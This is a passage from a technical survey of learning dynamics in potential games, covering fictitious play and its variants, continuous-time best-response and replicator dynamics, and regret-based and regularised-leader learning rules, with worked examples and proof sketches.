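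*Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) shows that such drift can occur even if the player does not remember which way the share was moving. Consider a player with two actions that always tie. The player starts with the second action and then tries the first. After that, the player reduces the share of the second action to lowest terms, and plays that action next if the numerator is odd and the first action if it is even. The share is 1/2 after 2, 4, 8, 16, ... rounds but 2/3 after 3, 6, 12, 24, ... rounds, so it never converges. A different tie-breaking rule would make it converge. For certain zero-sum games, however, Moon proves that no tie-breaking rule can make a player's frequencies converge to a single point if they start outside the equilibrium set.

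Finally, the theorem gives no rate. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games* (2023) points out that the round by which the frequencies are close to equilibrium depends on the particular sequence of play. We can get a bound for the best round so far from the sum in the proof, but it is very weak. For two players and a potential that ranges from 0 to 1, some round among the first $T$ has gaps that add up to at most about

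$$\frac{2.3}{\ln(1 + T/2)}.$$

Guaranteeing a total of 0.01 this way would take about $10^{100}$ rounds. Play is often much faster, as in the unequal coordination game, but it can also be extremely slow.

### Inertia and sampling

Several variants aim for a pure equilibrium. One is joint-strategy fictitious play with inertia. Each player keeps track of what every action would have earned on average against the others' actual joint play, and best-responds to these averages instead of treating the others as independent. For an action $a_i$, the average $V_i(a_i)$ is easy to update after the others play $a_{-i}$ in round $t+1$:

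$$V_i(a_i) \leftarrow V_i(a_i) + \frac{u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - V_i(a_i)}{t+1}.$$

Ordinary fictitious play needs far more computation in large games, because the expected payoff of an action is a sum over all combinations of the other players' actions. In the earlier example of a bet on two players who alternate between matches, the third player could also see from joint averages that the bet had always won.

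With two players, however, joint and ordinary fictitious play are the same rule, so keeping joint averages does not prevent permanent mismatches in the matching game. Adding inertia does, as it does when players best-respond to each other's last actions. Kiatsupaibul and colleagues note that joint fictitious play with inertia converges to pure equilibria, but that the user has to choose its parameters.

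Sampled fictitious play also saves computation by having players best-respond to random draws from the history of play instead of computing exact expectations. The original version needs a number of draws that grows each round, and a later version needs only one draw per round but requires tuning. According to Kiatsupaibul and colleagues, neither is guaranteed to find a pure equilibrium.

Kiatsupaibul and colleagues' own method, Monte Carlo fictitious play, draws one past action for each player, has every player best-respond to these draws, and adds the responses to the history. It stops when the responses form a pure equilibrium. In the matching game, a mismatch in the first draw leads to two rounds of mismatched responses, after which each player's history contains both actions once. The next draw has an even chance of being a match, in which case both players respond with the matched action.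 Kiatsupaibul and colleagues prove that the method finds a pure equilibrium with probability one in every identical-interest game where players earn something only if they all choose the same action. They leave open whether it does so in all identical-interest games.

To cover the remaining games, they convert the original game into one where the players move in sequence, with a separate player for each possible history of earlier moves. In the unequal coordination game, this gives one row player and two column players, one who responds to Top and one who responds to Bottom. Suppose play is at the worse equilibrium, (Bottom, Right). While the row player plays Bottom, the choice of the column player who responds to Top does not affect payoffs, so this player picks at random. Once this player picks Left, the row player's best response is to switch to Top and earn 2 instead of 1.

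With this change, the method finds a pure equilibrium of the original game with probability one and, if it keeps running, eventually finds one with the highest common payoff, although confirming that no better one exists is impractical in large games. The method is better suited to computation than to modeling independent learners, because a central coordinator has to send the random draws to all players.

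### Taking turns in games with an ordinal potential

Monderer and Shapley's proof does not extend to ordinal potentials, because changes in such a potential need not match the players' gains in size. Berger (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, found a much simpler argument for two players who take turns, as George Brown originally described when he invented fictitious play. The row player moves first in each round, and the column player then responds to the row player's frequencies *including* that move. Later authors mostly let both players update at once, and the original version gradually disappeared from the literature.

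Berger proves that in every nondegenerate two-player game with an ordinal potential, players who take turns in this way eventually play the same pure equilibrium in every round. Here, a game is nondegenerate if no player gets the same payoff from two different actions against the same pure action of the opponent.

The argument uses what Monderer and Sela call the improvement principle. Suppose the row player switches from $a$ to $a'$ after the column player has played $c$. Before that round, $a$ was a best response to the column player's frequencies, and after it $a'$ is. Only the addition of $c$ can have changed the comparison, so $a'$ must be better than $a$ against $c$. If the column player then switches from $c$ to $c'$, the same reasoning shows that $c'$ is better than $c$ against $a'$. The players have therefore moved along an improvement path from $(a, c)$ through $(a', c)$ to $(a',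 c')$. If they switched infinitely often, some joint action would recur and the path would form an improvement cycle, which is impossible in a game with an ordinal potential.

If both players update at once, the principle shows only that $a'$ beats $a$ against $c$, and that $c'$ beats $c$ against $a$. Neither comparison involves the opponent's new action. In the matching game, both players can switch from one mismatch to the other, although no improvement path connects the two. Monderer and Sela discuss a coordination game with eight actions per player in which the players cycle forever through six mismatches, always switching together, and the frequencies do not approach equilibrium. That game has no ordinal potential, however. Berger conjectured, but did not prove, that simultaneous fictitious play typically converges in nondegenerate games with an ordinal potential. Berger's earlier paper,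 *Two More Classes of Games with the Fictitious Play Property* (2004), proves that the continuous-time version converges in these games.

### When a player is always indifferent

Berger needs nondegeneracy because ties can let a player keep switching without gaining anything. In *A 2×2 Game without the Fictitious Play Property*, Monderer and Sela gave an example from 1996 where this prevents the frequencies from approaching equilibrium. One of the two players in their game has two identical actions. The following game is of this type:

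| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

The row player always gets 0, and the column player wants to match Left with Top and Right with Bottom. Only the column player gains by switching, so improvement paths have at most one step, and the column player's payoff is a generalised ordinal potential. But the game has no ordinal potential, because such a function would have to stay the same whenever the row player switches, and yet be higher at Left than at Right against Top and lower against Bottom.

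Suppose the row player breaks ties by playing Top once, Bottom twice, Top four times, Bottom eight times and so on. The share of Top then keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. The column player switches whenever the share of Top crosses 1/2, so the share of Left swings over the same range with a delay. By the end of each long run of Top, the share of Top is about 2/3 and the share of Left about 5/9. The column player's expected payoff at these frequencies is 14/27, but playing Left would give 18/27. The gap between these payoffs returns to about 0.15 at the end of every run, so it does not converge to zero.

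In an exact potential game, indifference cannot have this effect. Moving an indifferent player alone leaves Φ unchanged, and the second-order terms account for any effect of simultaneous moves. Here, by contrast, the row player's switches lower the column player's expected payoff without lowering the row player's own, so nothing limits how often the column player's gap can recover. Berger notes that Monderer and Sela's example also works when players take turns.

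### Games played in sequence

When players move in sequence, they see only the moves that occur, so they get no new evidence about what a player would do at a decision point that player never reaches. Castiglione and Arslan study this problem in games where all players have the same payoff. A decision point may cover several positions that the player cannot tell apart, but players never forget what they once knew. Each player who reaches a decision point picks the best move, assuming that all other moves, including the player's own later ones, follow past frequencies. The frequencies at a decision point change only when play reaches it, with a step size of one over the number of visits.

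The main steps of Monderer and Shapley's proof still work, but the increase in the common payoff now includes only the gaps at the decision points that play reaches in that round. The sum therefore shows only that the gap at a frequently visited point is small when play reaches it. Between visits, the gap could grow again as other frequencies change. Castiglione and Arslan rule this out by assuming that the gap at a decision point never rises in a round when play does not reach it. Under this assumption, they prove that the frequencies approach the set of Nash equilibria.

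The assumption holds if players always know which position they are in. More generally, it holds if, whenever a player cannot tell several positions apart, either all moves from them end the game or all lead to the same decision point. Simultaneous-move games meet this condition, so the result extends the original theorem. In these games, if play in round $t$ does not reach a decision point, the estimated chance of reaching it is multiplied by $t/(t+1)$, while the frequencies from that point on stay the same. The gap at that point is weighted by the chance of reaching it, so it shrinks by the same factor.

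If play reaches a point in the game only finitely often, the estimated probability of reaching it goes to zero, so mistakes there do not rule out a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the row player in the unequal coordination game moves first, and the column player sees the move. If the row player initially believes that the column player would answer Top with Right, Top seems to be worth 0 and Bottom 1. The row player then always chooses Bottom and never learns that the column player would answer Top with Left, which would give both players 2.

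Castiglione and Arslan get a stronger result by adding inertia and fading memory. Each visit moves the frequencies a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest move, so recent moves count for more. Players keep their previous move at a decision point if it is still a best response, and otherwise repeat it with some fixed probability. With probability one, the players eventually repeat a single sequence of moves forever, and the frequencies converge to one equilibrium. Their result no longer requires the assumption about unvisited decision points.

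The proof relies on improvement by one player at a time, because the steps do not shrink and it therefore cannot rely on a finite sum of losses. Inertia gives the players a positive chance of repeating the same sequence of moves until their memory of earlier play fades and they are nearly certain the repetition will continue. They then either keep to it forever or someone eventually prefers a different move. If someone does, there is a positive chance that only one player deviates. The new outcome either has not yet occurred in this chain of deviations or has a strictly higher common payoff than the last. If the game has $z$ possible outcomes, at most $z(z-1)$ such deviations can occur in a row. From any history, the players therefore have at least some fixed positive chance of settling down, so they almost surely do so eventually.

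The theorem requires every outcome to have a different payoff, since there would be no minimum gain if two outcomes had equal payoffs. Neither the matching game nor the unequal coordination game meets this condition, because both mismatches have a payoff of 0.

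## Continuous-time dynamics and the instability of mixed equilibria

In fictitious play, simultaneous moves can lower the potential Φ, but the loss shrinks with the square of the step size. If players adjust continuously, Φ never falls. Continuous time also makes it easier to see why players rarely end up at a mixed equilibrium.

### Two ways to climb the potential

Under best-response dynamics, each player's strategy moves steadily towards a best response $b_i$ to the others' current strategies:

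$$\dot x_i = b_i - x_i.$$

One interpretation is that there is a large population for each player, and a small fraction of its members switch to a best response at each moment. A short time $h$ works like a round of fictitious play with step size $h$. The loss from simultaneous moves is of order $h^2$, so it vanishes when we divide by $h$ and let $h$ go to zero, which leaves only the players' own gains:

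$$\frac{d\Phi}{dt} = \sum_i \text{gap}_i(x).$$

If the highest and lowest values of Φ differ by $R$, the sum of the gaps averages at most $R/T$ over the first $T$ units of time. The gaps change at a bounded rate, which rules out recurring spikes, so they converge to zero.

The replicator equation describes populations in which an action spreads if it earns more than the average:

$$\dot x_i(a) = x_i(a)\,\big[u_i(a, x_{-i}) - u_i(x)\big].$$

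Here each player again has a separate population. (If a single population plays against itself, expected utility is no longer multilinear.) To find the rate of change of Φ, we multiply the rate of change of each probability by the matching entry of the utility vector and add up the products. For player $i$, this gives the average squared utility of the actions minus the square of their average utility, which is their variance:

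$$\frac{d\Phi}{dt} = \sum_i \text{Var}_{a \sim x_i}\big[u_i(a, x_{-i})\big].$$

For example, when both players in the unequal coordination game choose by tossing a fair coin, one action earns 1 on average and the other 1/2. Each player's gap is 1/4 and each variance is 1/16, so Φ rises at a rate of 1/2 under best-response dynamics and 1/8 under the replicator equation.

The variance is also zero at some points that are not equilibria. At (Top, Right), either player would gain by switching alone, but each uses only one action, so the payoffs of the actions in use do not vary. An action with probability zero stays at zero under the replicator equation, however high its payoff. Every pure joint action is therefore a rest point, and so is any joint strategy at which each player's actions in use all have the same expected payoff.

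These extra rest points do not attract paths that start with every action in use. If such a path converged to a point where some unused action earned more than the average, that action's probability would grow exponentially near the limit, but convergence requires it to go to zero.

As with fictitious play, a rising potential does not by itself rule out endless drift along a continuum of equilibria. In *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games via Computing Regions of Attraction* (2014), Panageas and Piliouras rule it out for congestion games with affine costs and for networks of two-player coordination games. They take a point $z$ that the path keeps returning to, and measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the current strategies from $z$, plus a penalty for using actions that do worse than average at $z$. Near $z$ this quantity only falls, so a path that comes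 close enough to $z$ converges to it.

### From continuous time to rounds

In fictitious play, the frequencies change by $(b_i - x_i)/(t+1)$ after round $t$, which is a step of size $1/(t+1)$ along the best-response dynamics. Stochastic approximation theory makes this connection precise by measuring time as the sum of the step sizes. Late in the process the steps are tiny, so the frequencies stay close to some solution of the continuous dynamics over any fixed length of this rescaled time. The rule may also be random, as when players draw their actions from mixed strategies. The random errors average out if their mean is zero and the squares of the step sizes have a finite sum. The step sizes themselves must have an infinite sum so that the rescaled time goes to infinity.

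Under these conditions, the frequencies can keep returning only to points that the continuous dynamics could revisit forever if given arbitrarily small nudges. In a finite potential game, Φ takes only finitely many values at equilibria and rises along the dynamics everywhere else, so arbitrarily small nudges cannot bring a path back to a non-equilibrium point it has left. The frequencies must therefore approach the set of equilibria.

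The standard theory assumes that the velocity is a smooth function of the current state, but best responses jump and can be tied. Benaïm, Hofbauer and Sorin (2005) extend the theory in *Stochastic Approximation, Differential Inclusions* to dynamics that allow a set of velocities at each point, and apply it to fictitious play in potential games.

After $t$ rounds of fictitious play, the elapsed clock time is $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/t$, or roughly $\ln t$. A distance that shrinks like $e^{-s}$ in clock time $s$ therefore shrinks like $1/t$ in rounds. For instance, when play in the unequal coordination game starts at (Top, Right), the shares of Top and Left are both exactly $1 - 1/t$ from round 2 on. The same conversion turns $R/T$ into $R/\ln t$, which is why the earlier bound for fictitious play contains a logarithm.

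Every ten additional units of clock time multiply the number of rounds by about 22,000. Exponential convergence in continuous time is therefore compatible with the proof in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games* that convergence can take a number of rounds exponential in the number of actions.

### Which starts lead to the mixed equilibrium

In the unequal coordination game, the row player prefers Top when the probability $q$ of Left is above 1/3, and the column player prefers Left when the probability $p$ of Top is above 1/3. Under best-response dynamics, the players go to (Top, Left) if both probabilities start above 1/3 and to (Bottom, Right) if both start below.

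Suppose instead that $p$ starts above 1/3 and $q$ below. The row player then moves towards Bottom and the column player towards Left, so $p$ falls and $q$ rises. If $q$ reaches 1/3 first, both probabilities are now at least 1/3 and the players go to (Top, Left). If $p$ gets there first, they go to (Bottom, Right). They reach the mixed equilibrium only if both probabilities arrive at the same moment, which requires

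$$2p + q = 1.$$

These starts form a line segment from $(p,q) = (1/2, 0)$ to $(1/3, 1/3)$, and a mirror-image segment runs from $(0, 1/2)$ to the same point. The segments have zero area and divide the square of possible starts into two regions. Starts in five sixths of the square lead to (Top, Left), and starts in one sixth lead to (Bottom, Right).

Once the players are at the mixed equilibrium, they are indifferent and can stay for any length of time before leaving for either pure equilibrium. The dynamics therefore have many solutions from starting points that lead to the mixed equilibrium, and no bound on the convergence time holds for all of them.

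The replicator equation has a different boundary. Panageas and Piliouras find it with an invariant, a quantity that stays constant along each path. In two-player coordination games with an equilibrium in which every action is used, one invariant is the divergence of the row player's strategy from equilibrium minus the column player's. For the unequal coordination game, this means that the ratio

$$\frac{p(1-p)^2}{q(1-q)^2}$$

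never changes. It equals 1 at the mixed equilibrium, so any path that converges there must start where it equals 1. Apart from the diagonal $p = q$, along which the players move away from the mixed equilibrium, these points form the curve

$$p^2 + pq + q^2 - 2(p+q) + 1 = 0,$$

which runs from (Top, Right) through the mixed equilibrium to (Bottom, Left). It too has zero area, but now about 73.6% of starts lead to (Top, Left) and 26.4% to (Bottom, Right). Panageas and Piliouras obtain the same shares for a version of the Stag Hunt, with the larger one going to the equilibrium whose actions are best responses to a coin toss.

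The potential does not determine which equilibrium the players reach. Starting from $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.1$, best-response dynamics lead to (Top, Left) and the replicator equation leads to (Bottom, Right), although Φ rises along both paths.

The same geometry explains why fictitious play can approach the mixed equilibrium in the matching game. The best-response dynamics there reach that equilibrium from every point on the line $p + q = 1$, which includes both pure mismatches and the opening beliefs of 3/4 that made the players mismatch forever. In the unequal coordination game, the two segments contain no pure joint action, so play that starts in pure actions avoids them.

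### Why almost every path ends at a pure equilibrium

Swenson, Murray and Kar (2017), in *On Best-Response Dynamics in Potential Games*, prove that in almost every potential game, with any number of players and actions, the best-response dynamics have a unique solution from almost every starting point, and that this solution converges to a pure equilibrium exponentially fast. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have zero volume.

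The proof first shows that a path can converge to a mixed equilibrium only by reaching it in finite time. It then shows that the set of starting points whose paths do this has zero volume.

Best-response paths that converge to a mixed equilibrium at which every action is in use reach it in finite time. Near such an equilibrium, Φ differs from its equilibrium value by at most a multiple of the squared distance to the equilibrium, because its first derivatives are zero there. But Φ rises at a rate at least proportional to the distance, because the payoff differences between a player's actions grow in proportion to the distance, and a best response puts no probability on the worse actions, which the player still uses with substantial probability.

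In the unequal coordination game, let $s$ be the distance of $p$ from 1/3 on the segment that starts at $(1/2, 0)$. On this segment, Φ is $6s^2$ below its value at the mixed equilibrium and rises at a rate of at least $4s$. While $s$ falls from σ to σ/2, Φ rises at a rate of at least 2σ. It can rise by at most $6\sigma^2$ before it reaches that value, so this halving takes at most 3σ units of time. The time bound halves with each further halving of $s$, so the players reach the mixed equilibrium within 6σ units of time.

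Under the replicator equation, by contrast, Φ rises at a rate given by a variance, which depends on the squares of the payoff differences. Near the mixed equilibrium, this rate is only proportional to the squared distance, and a path on the boundary curve slows down as it approaches the equilibrium and never reaches it. Panageas and Piliouras therefore use a standard theorem about smooth dynamics near unstable rest points. They prove that, for the two classes of games above, the set of starting points from which the replicator equation converges to an unstable rest point has zero volume. The theorem does not apply to best-response dynamics because they change direction abruptly at points of indifference.

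**Few starts can arrive.** As long as nobody's best response changes, every path moves straight towards the same target, and all distances shrink like $e^{-t}$. If the players have κ free probabilities in total, volume shrinks like $e^{-\kappa t}$, which is never zero. (Swenson, Murray and Kar give the rate of shrinkage as 1 instead of κ, but this does not affect their argument.)

Changes in best responses do not contract volume either. The row player's indifference depends only on $q$, so the row player changes direction on the horizontal line $q = 1/3$. Only the row player's velocity jumps there, and it is parallel to the line. The velocity component perpendicular to the line is the same on both sides, so paths do not bunch together as they cross.

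The starting points of all paths that enter a small disc around the mixed equilibrium within time $T$ cover an area at most proportional to the disc's circumference, with a factor that depends on $T$. As the disc shrinks to a point, that area goes to zero. This holds for every $T$, so the set of starting points from which a path ever reaches the equilibrium has zero area. With more free probabilities, the same argument applies to any target set with at least two dimensions fewer than the strategy space.

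Those two missing dimensions matter when some actions are unused at the mixed equilibrium. Suppose the column player in the unequal coordination game has a third action that always gives both players a payoff of 0. The probability of this action shrinks like $e^{-t}$ but never reaches zero, so a path that starts with positive probability on it cannot reach the mixed equilibrium in finite time. The path can still reach the curve on which $p = 1/3$ and Right is twice as likely as Left, where the row player is indifferent and the column player is indifferent between Left and Right. The strategy space now has three dimensions and the curve has one, so the volume argument still applies. Swenson and colleagues treat all such equilibria this way, by projecting the path onto the game that contains only the actions used at the equilibrium.

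### Why the game has to be regular

The proof uses both conditions that define a regular game, which almost all potential games meet. The first is that players use all their best responses at an equilibrium, so unused actions are strictly worse and their probabilities decrease when play is near the equilibrium. The second is that the restricted Hessian is invertible, so payoff differences grow in proportion to distance from the equilibrium. Regularity also makes the number of equilibria finite, so the exceptional starting points for all the mixed equilibria together have zero volume.

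Without regularity, the theorem can fail completely. If both players get 1 when the row player chooses Top and 0 otherwise, the column player's choice never affects either payoff. A column player who starts with a mixture can keep it forever, and no starting point has a unique solution.

The replicator equation can also converge to mixed equilibria in a degenerate game. In the earlier example, Top gives both players 0, while Bottom gives both 1 against Left and −1 against Right. If Bottom and Left both start with probability 0.1, the probability of Bottom falls toward 0 before Left becomes likely enough to make Bottom worthwhile. In the limit, Top is played with certainty and Left with probability about 0.127. Nearby starting points lead to similar mixtures, so the set of exceptional starting points has positive area. From the same start, best-response dynamics reach (Bottom, Left), where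 both players get 1.

Even in regular games, the exceptional starting points may be natural ones. The game with three drivers is regular and has seven equilibria. Three are pure. In three others, one driver takes Road A and the other two choose each road with probability 1/2. In the last, each driver takes Road A with probability 3/4. If all three start with the same probability of taking Road A, they have the same best response and move together until they reach 3/4. This takes $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, units of time if they all start on Road B. Their expected travel times total 75 minutes at this equilibrium, compared with 65 at a pure equilibrium. The set of starting points with three equal probabilities has zero volume, but identical drivers with the same information might well start there.

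### Speed and the Harris conjecture

The exponential rate follows easily once we know that a path converges to a pure equilibrium $x^*$. In a regular game this equilibrium is strict, so $x^*$ is the only best response to every joint strategy close to it. From some time on, the players therefore move straight towards $x^*$, and their distance from it is at most

$$c\,e^{-t}.$$

In the unequal coordination game, every path that does not reach the mixed equilibrium settles on its final target within $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$ units of time. In general, the constant $c$ depends on the game and the starting point, and can be arbitrarily large if the game is nearly degenerate.

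Harris proved an exponential rate of convergence for zero-sum games and conjectured the same for every weighted potential game, with a constant that may depend on the path. Swenson and Kar (2017), in *On the Exponential Rate of Convergence of Fictitious Play in Potential Games*, confirmed this for almost every exact potential game and almost every starting point. Their later paper with Murray extends the result to weighted potential games and, in regular games, to every path. A path that rests at a mixed equilibrium before moving on has a larger constant. Swenson, Murray and Kar describe the conjecture as resolved, but their proof assumes regularity and so excludes the degenerate games covered by Harris's conjecture.

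Monderer and Shapley conjectured that fictitious play in a typical two-player potential game converges to a pure equilibrium. Swenson and colleagues point out that the continuous-time version has now been proved for almost every starting point and any number of players. This does not settle the conjecture for play in rounds, because stochastic approximation shows only that the frequencies of play approach the set of equilibria, which includes the mixed ones. Fictitious play in rounds can also start from only finitely many pure joint actions, and all of them might be among the starting points that the continuous-time result excludes.

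### When players can learn a mixed equilibrium

Mixed equilibria are not unstable in every game, and *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) gives a test for which ones players can learn. It assumes that players always move in a direction that improves their own payoff, though not necessarily the steepest one. Let $J$ be the matrix describing how each player's incentives change with everyone's strategies. Near an equilibrium where every action is used, the behaviour of such players depends on the eigenvalues of $H^{-1}J$, where $H$ is a positive-definite matrix with a separate block for each player. So and Ma call the equilibrium uniformly stable if these eigenvalues are purely imaginary for every such $H$.

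So and Ma apply the test to smoothed best responses, in which each player maximises expected utility minus β times a convex penalty that favours mixing. In each round, the players move a fraction η of the way towards these responses. If the equilibrium is unique and the test holds in a region around it, players who start close enough converge for any β, provided η is small enough. With suitable choices of β and η, they approach the exact equilibrium at a rate of about $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds. Matching pennies passes the test. If an equilibrium fails the test, So and Ma prove that for at least one penalty the rule becomes unstable when β is small, whatever η is. They expect this to be true of almost all penalties.

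In a regular potential game, every smoothed rule of this kind, not just some, becomes unstable near the mixed equilibrium once β is small enough. $J$ is then the Hessian of Φ, which is symmetric, so all the eigenvalues of $H^{-1}J$ are real. They sum to zero because the diagonal blocks of $J$ are zero, and none of them is zero because the game is regular. At least one is therefore positive for every $H$.

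The matching game shows how small β has to be. With the usual entropy penalty, the smoothed equilibrium is at $p = q = 1/2$ for every β. If both players lean slightly towards Top and Left, each round multiplies the lean by

$$1 - \eta + \frac{\eta}{2\beta}.$$

The equilibrium is therefore stable for β above 1/2 and unstable below. With β = 1/4 and η = 0.1, the lean grows by 10% per round.

So and Ma also link stability to welfare. If an equilibrium passes the test throughout a region around it, no nearby joint strategy is better for all players, ignoring the part of each player's payoff that depends only on the others' strategies. The mixed equilibrium of the unequal coordination game fails this condition too, since both players gain if they raise $p$ and $q$ together. Leaving this equilibrium makes them better off, but they may still end up at the worse pure equilibrium.

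## Gradient, multiplicative-weights and regret-based learning

When players adjust their mixed strategies in rounds instead of continuously, simultaneous moves can again lower Φ. Whether Φ falls depends on the learning rule, the step size and whether the players move simultaneously or take turns.

### Five learning rules

In round $t$, player $i$ uses a mixed strategy $x_i^t$ and then observes the utility vector $v_i^t$ against the others' current strategies. Five common rules turn these vectors into the next strategy. The first three use a step size $\eta$.

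- Projected gradient ascent adds $\eta v_i^t$ to the current strategy and then moves to the nearest probability distribution.
- Multiplicative weights multiplies the probability of each action $a$ by $e^{\eta v_i^t(a)}$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one.
- Follow the regularised leader chooses the strategy with the highest total payoff against all past rounds, minus a convex penalty $h$, the regulariser, that favours mixing:

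$$x_i^{t+1} = \arg\max_{x} \Big\{ \Big\langle x, \sum_{\tau \le t} v_i^\tau \Big\rangle - \frac{1}{\eta}\, h(x) \Big\}.$$

- Regret matching keeps a running regret for each action, which is what the action would have earned so far minus what the player did earn. The player uses actions in proportion to their positive regrets, and repeats the last strategy if no regret is positive.
- Regret matching+ works in the same way, but resets negative regrets to zero after every round.

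Multiplicative weights is a special case of follow the regularised leader, with negative entropy as the regulariser and a uniform starting strategy. If the regulariser is half the squared length of $x$, follow the regularised leader projects η times the sum of all past utility vectors. Projected gradient ascent instead uses only the current strategy and the latest utility vector. With two players and no regulariser, follow the regularised leader becomes fictitious play.

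Suppose both players in the unequal coordination game play each action with probability 1/2. The row player's utility vector is then 1 for Top and 1/2 for Bottom. With step size η = 0.1, projected gradient ascent raises the probability of Top to 0.525, and multiplicative weights raises it to about 0.512. Regret matching has no step size. Top has a regret of 1/4 and Bottom has a regret of −1/4, so if there are no earlier regrets, the row player plays Top with probability 1 in the next round.

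### What low regret guarantees

A player has low regret if their regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Follow-the-regularised-leader achieves this against any sequence of utility vectors if its step size shrinks at a suitable rate, such as $1/\sqrt{t}$. Both versions of regret matching achieve it without tuning.

If every player's regret after $T$ rounds is at most $\varepsilon T$, no player could have gained more than $\varepsilon$ per round on average by committing to one action. By definition, the average joint distribution is then a coarse correlated equilibrium up to an error of $\varepsilon$. This guarantee is weak because a coarse correlated equilibrium can consist entirely of strictly dominated actions, meaning actions that are each worse than some alternative whatever the opponent does. *Learning with Bandit Feedback in Potential Games* (Heliou, Cohen and Mertikopoulos,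 2017) mentions a four-action variant of rock-paper-scissors with such an equilibrium.

Low regret does not imply small best-response gaps in potential games either. In the matching game, with $p$ and $q$ again the probabilities of Top and Left, suppose the players repeat these four rounds forever:

| Round | $p$ | $q$ | Expected payoff | Each player's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 5/8 | 1/8 |
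| 2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/8 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 |

Each player earns 1/2 on average. Any fixed action would also have earned 1/2, because the opponent's probabilities average 1/2. Regret is therefore zero after every fourth round, yet both players could gain at least 1/8 in every round. The average joint distribution also equals the mixed Nash equilibrium.

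In their 2025 paper on regret matching, Anagnostides and colleagues construct a similar cycle of four points for a polynomial in one variable. They note that gradient ascent would not produce this sequence. Such examples show that low regret alone is not enough, but a particular low-regret rule may still do better.

If the current strategies converge and every player has low regret, the limit is a Nash equilibrium. The utility vectors also converge, so each player's average regret per round approaches their best-response gap at the limit, and low regret requires that gap to be zero.

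Anagnostides and colleagues' 2026 paper on follow the regularised leader also shows how to use low-regret learning to reach an approximate equilibrium in any potential game. The players take turns, and each adopts the strategy their learning rule outputs only if it raises their current payoff by at least ε. If Φ has range $R$, they can make at most $R/\varepsilon$ such updates. While nobody moves, the utility vectors stay the same, so a low-regret rule must eventually produce a large enough improvement unless the players are already at a 2ε-Nash equilibrium. This can take many rounds because new payoffs have to outweigh the whole history of play, and the bound on the total number of rounds is exponential in $1/\varepsilon^2$.

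### Why follow the regularised leader raises the potential

Follow the regularised leader also has a one-step improvement property, which does not depend on regret. Anagnostides and colleagues prove this by first showing that each player's move would raise their own payoff if the others kept their strategies fixed, and then bounding the effect of simultaneous moves.

**One player's gain.** Write $S$ for the sum of player $i$'s utility vectors before round $t$, $v$ for the vector in round $t$, $x$ for the player's current strategy and $x'$ for the next one. Then $x$ maximises $\langle x, S\rangle - h(x)/\eta$, and $x'$ maximises the same expression with $S + v$ in place of $S$. Suppose the regulariser is 1-strongly convex, which means that it lies above each of its tangents by at least half the squared distance from the point of contact. Each maximiser then beats the other strategy by at least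 $\|x'-x\|^2/(2\eta)$:

$$\langle x, S\rangle - \tfrac{1}{\eta}h(x) \ge \langle x', S\rangle - \tfrac{1}{\eta}h(x') + \tfrac{1}{2\eta}\|x'-x\|^2,$$

$$\langle x', S+v\rangle - \tfrac{1}{\eta}h(x') \ge \langle x, S+v\rangle - \tfrac{1}{\eta}h(x) + \tfrac{1}{2\eta}\|x'-x\|^2.$$

If we add the two inequalities, $S$ and the regulariser cancel, which leaves

$$\langle x'-x, v\rangle \ge \frac{1}{\eta}\|x'-x\|^2.$$

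The left-hand side is the player's gain from moving alone, and therefore also the resulting change in Φ. (The regulariser cancels only if η is the same in both rounds.)

**Simultaneous moves.** As shown earlier, the corrections for simultaneous moves lower Φ by at most $L/2$ times the squared length of the joint move. Adding up the players' gains therefore gives

$$\Phi(x^{t+1}) - \Phi(x^t) \ge \Big(\frac{1}{\eta} - \frac{L}{2}\Big)\|x^{t+1}-x^t\|^2.$$

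If η is at most $1/L$, Φ rises by at least $\|x^{t+1}-x^t\|^2/(2\eta)$ in every round. If the players update in turn rather than simultaneously, there is no second-order correction to subtract, so any constant step size works.

The constant $L$ depends on how we measure distance. For the entropy regulariser, we measure it by the sum of the absolute changes in a player's probabilities. In the matching game, if $p$ changes by $s$ and $q$ by $t$, the two-mover term is $2st$, which is at least $-(s^2+t^2)$. The players move $2|s|$ and $2|t|$ in this distance, so $L = 1/2$ is enough. Multiplicative weights is therefore guaranteed to raise Φ by the amount above for steps up to 2. The bracket is still positive for any step below 4, so Φ cannot fall.

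### Small movements far from equilibrium

Since Φ can rise by at most $R$ in total, the squared lengths of the moves add up to at most $2\eta R$, and the moves must shrink to zero. For projected gradient ascent, small moves imply small best-response gaps. It satisfies the same inequality for one player's gain, and because it moves to the nearest probability distribution, a player who moves a distance $d$ has a gap of at most

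$$d\left(\frac{D}{\eta} + B\right),$$

where $D$ is the greatest possible distance between two strategies and $B$ bounds the length of the utility vector. Some round among the first $T$ has a move of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ at most, so the players reach an ε-Nash equilibrium at some point within order $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds.

Under follow-the-regularised-leader, however, a player's strategy can almost stop changing while it is still far from a best response. Anagnostides and colleagues give the example of a player with two actions who observes the utility vector $(1,0)$ for many rounds and then $(0,1)$. With multiplicative weights and η = 0.1, the first action is $e^{100}$ times as likely as the second after 1,000 rounds. When the payoffs reverse, the player could gain almost 1 by switching, but the next round changes the probabilities by less than $10^{-40}$. The two actions become equally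 likely only after another 1,000 rounds.

Projected gradient ascent responds immediately to the new payoffs. A player who plays the first action with probability 1 moves to probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 after one round. The sum of past utility vectors does not affect this move, so earlier success does not delay it.

The near-stop is temporary if the new payoffs persist. As shown above, follow-the-regularised-leader can converge only to a Nash equilibrium. But we cannot judge how near that equilibrium is from a rising potential and shrinking moves, and in later examples this inertia makes convergence exponentially slow.

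### What happens when the step is too large

In the matching game, it is convenient to describe multiplicative weights by log-odds, such as $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for Top. Each round adds $\eta(2q-1)$ to the log-odds of Top and $\eta(2p-1)$ to those of Left. If the players start with $q = 1-p$, this relation holds forever, and $p$ follows

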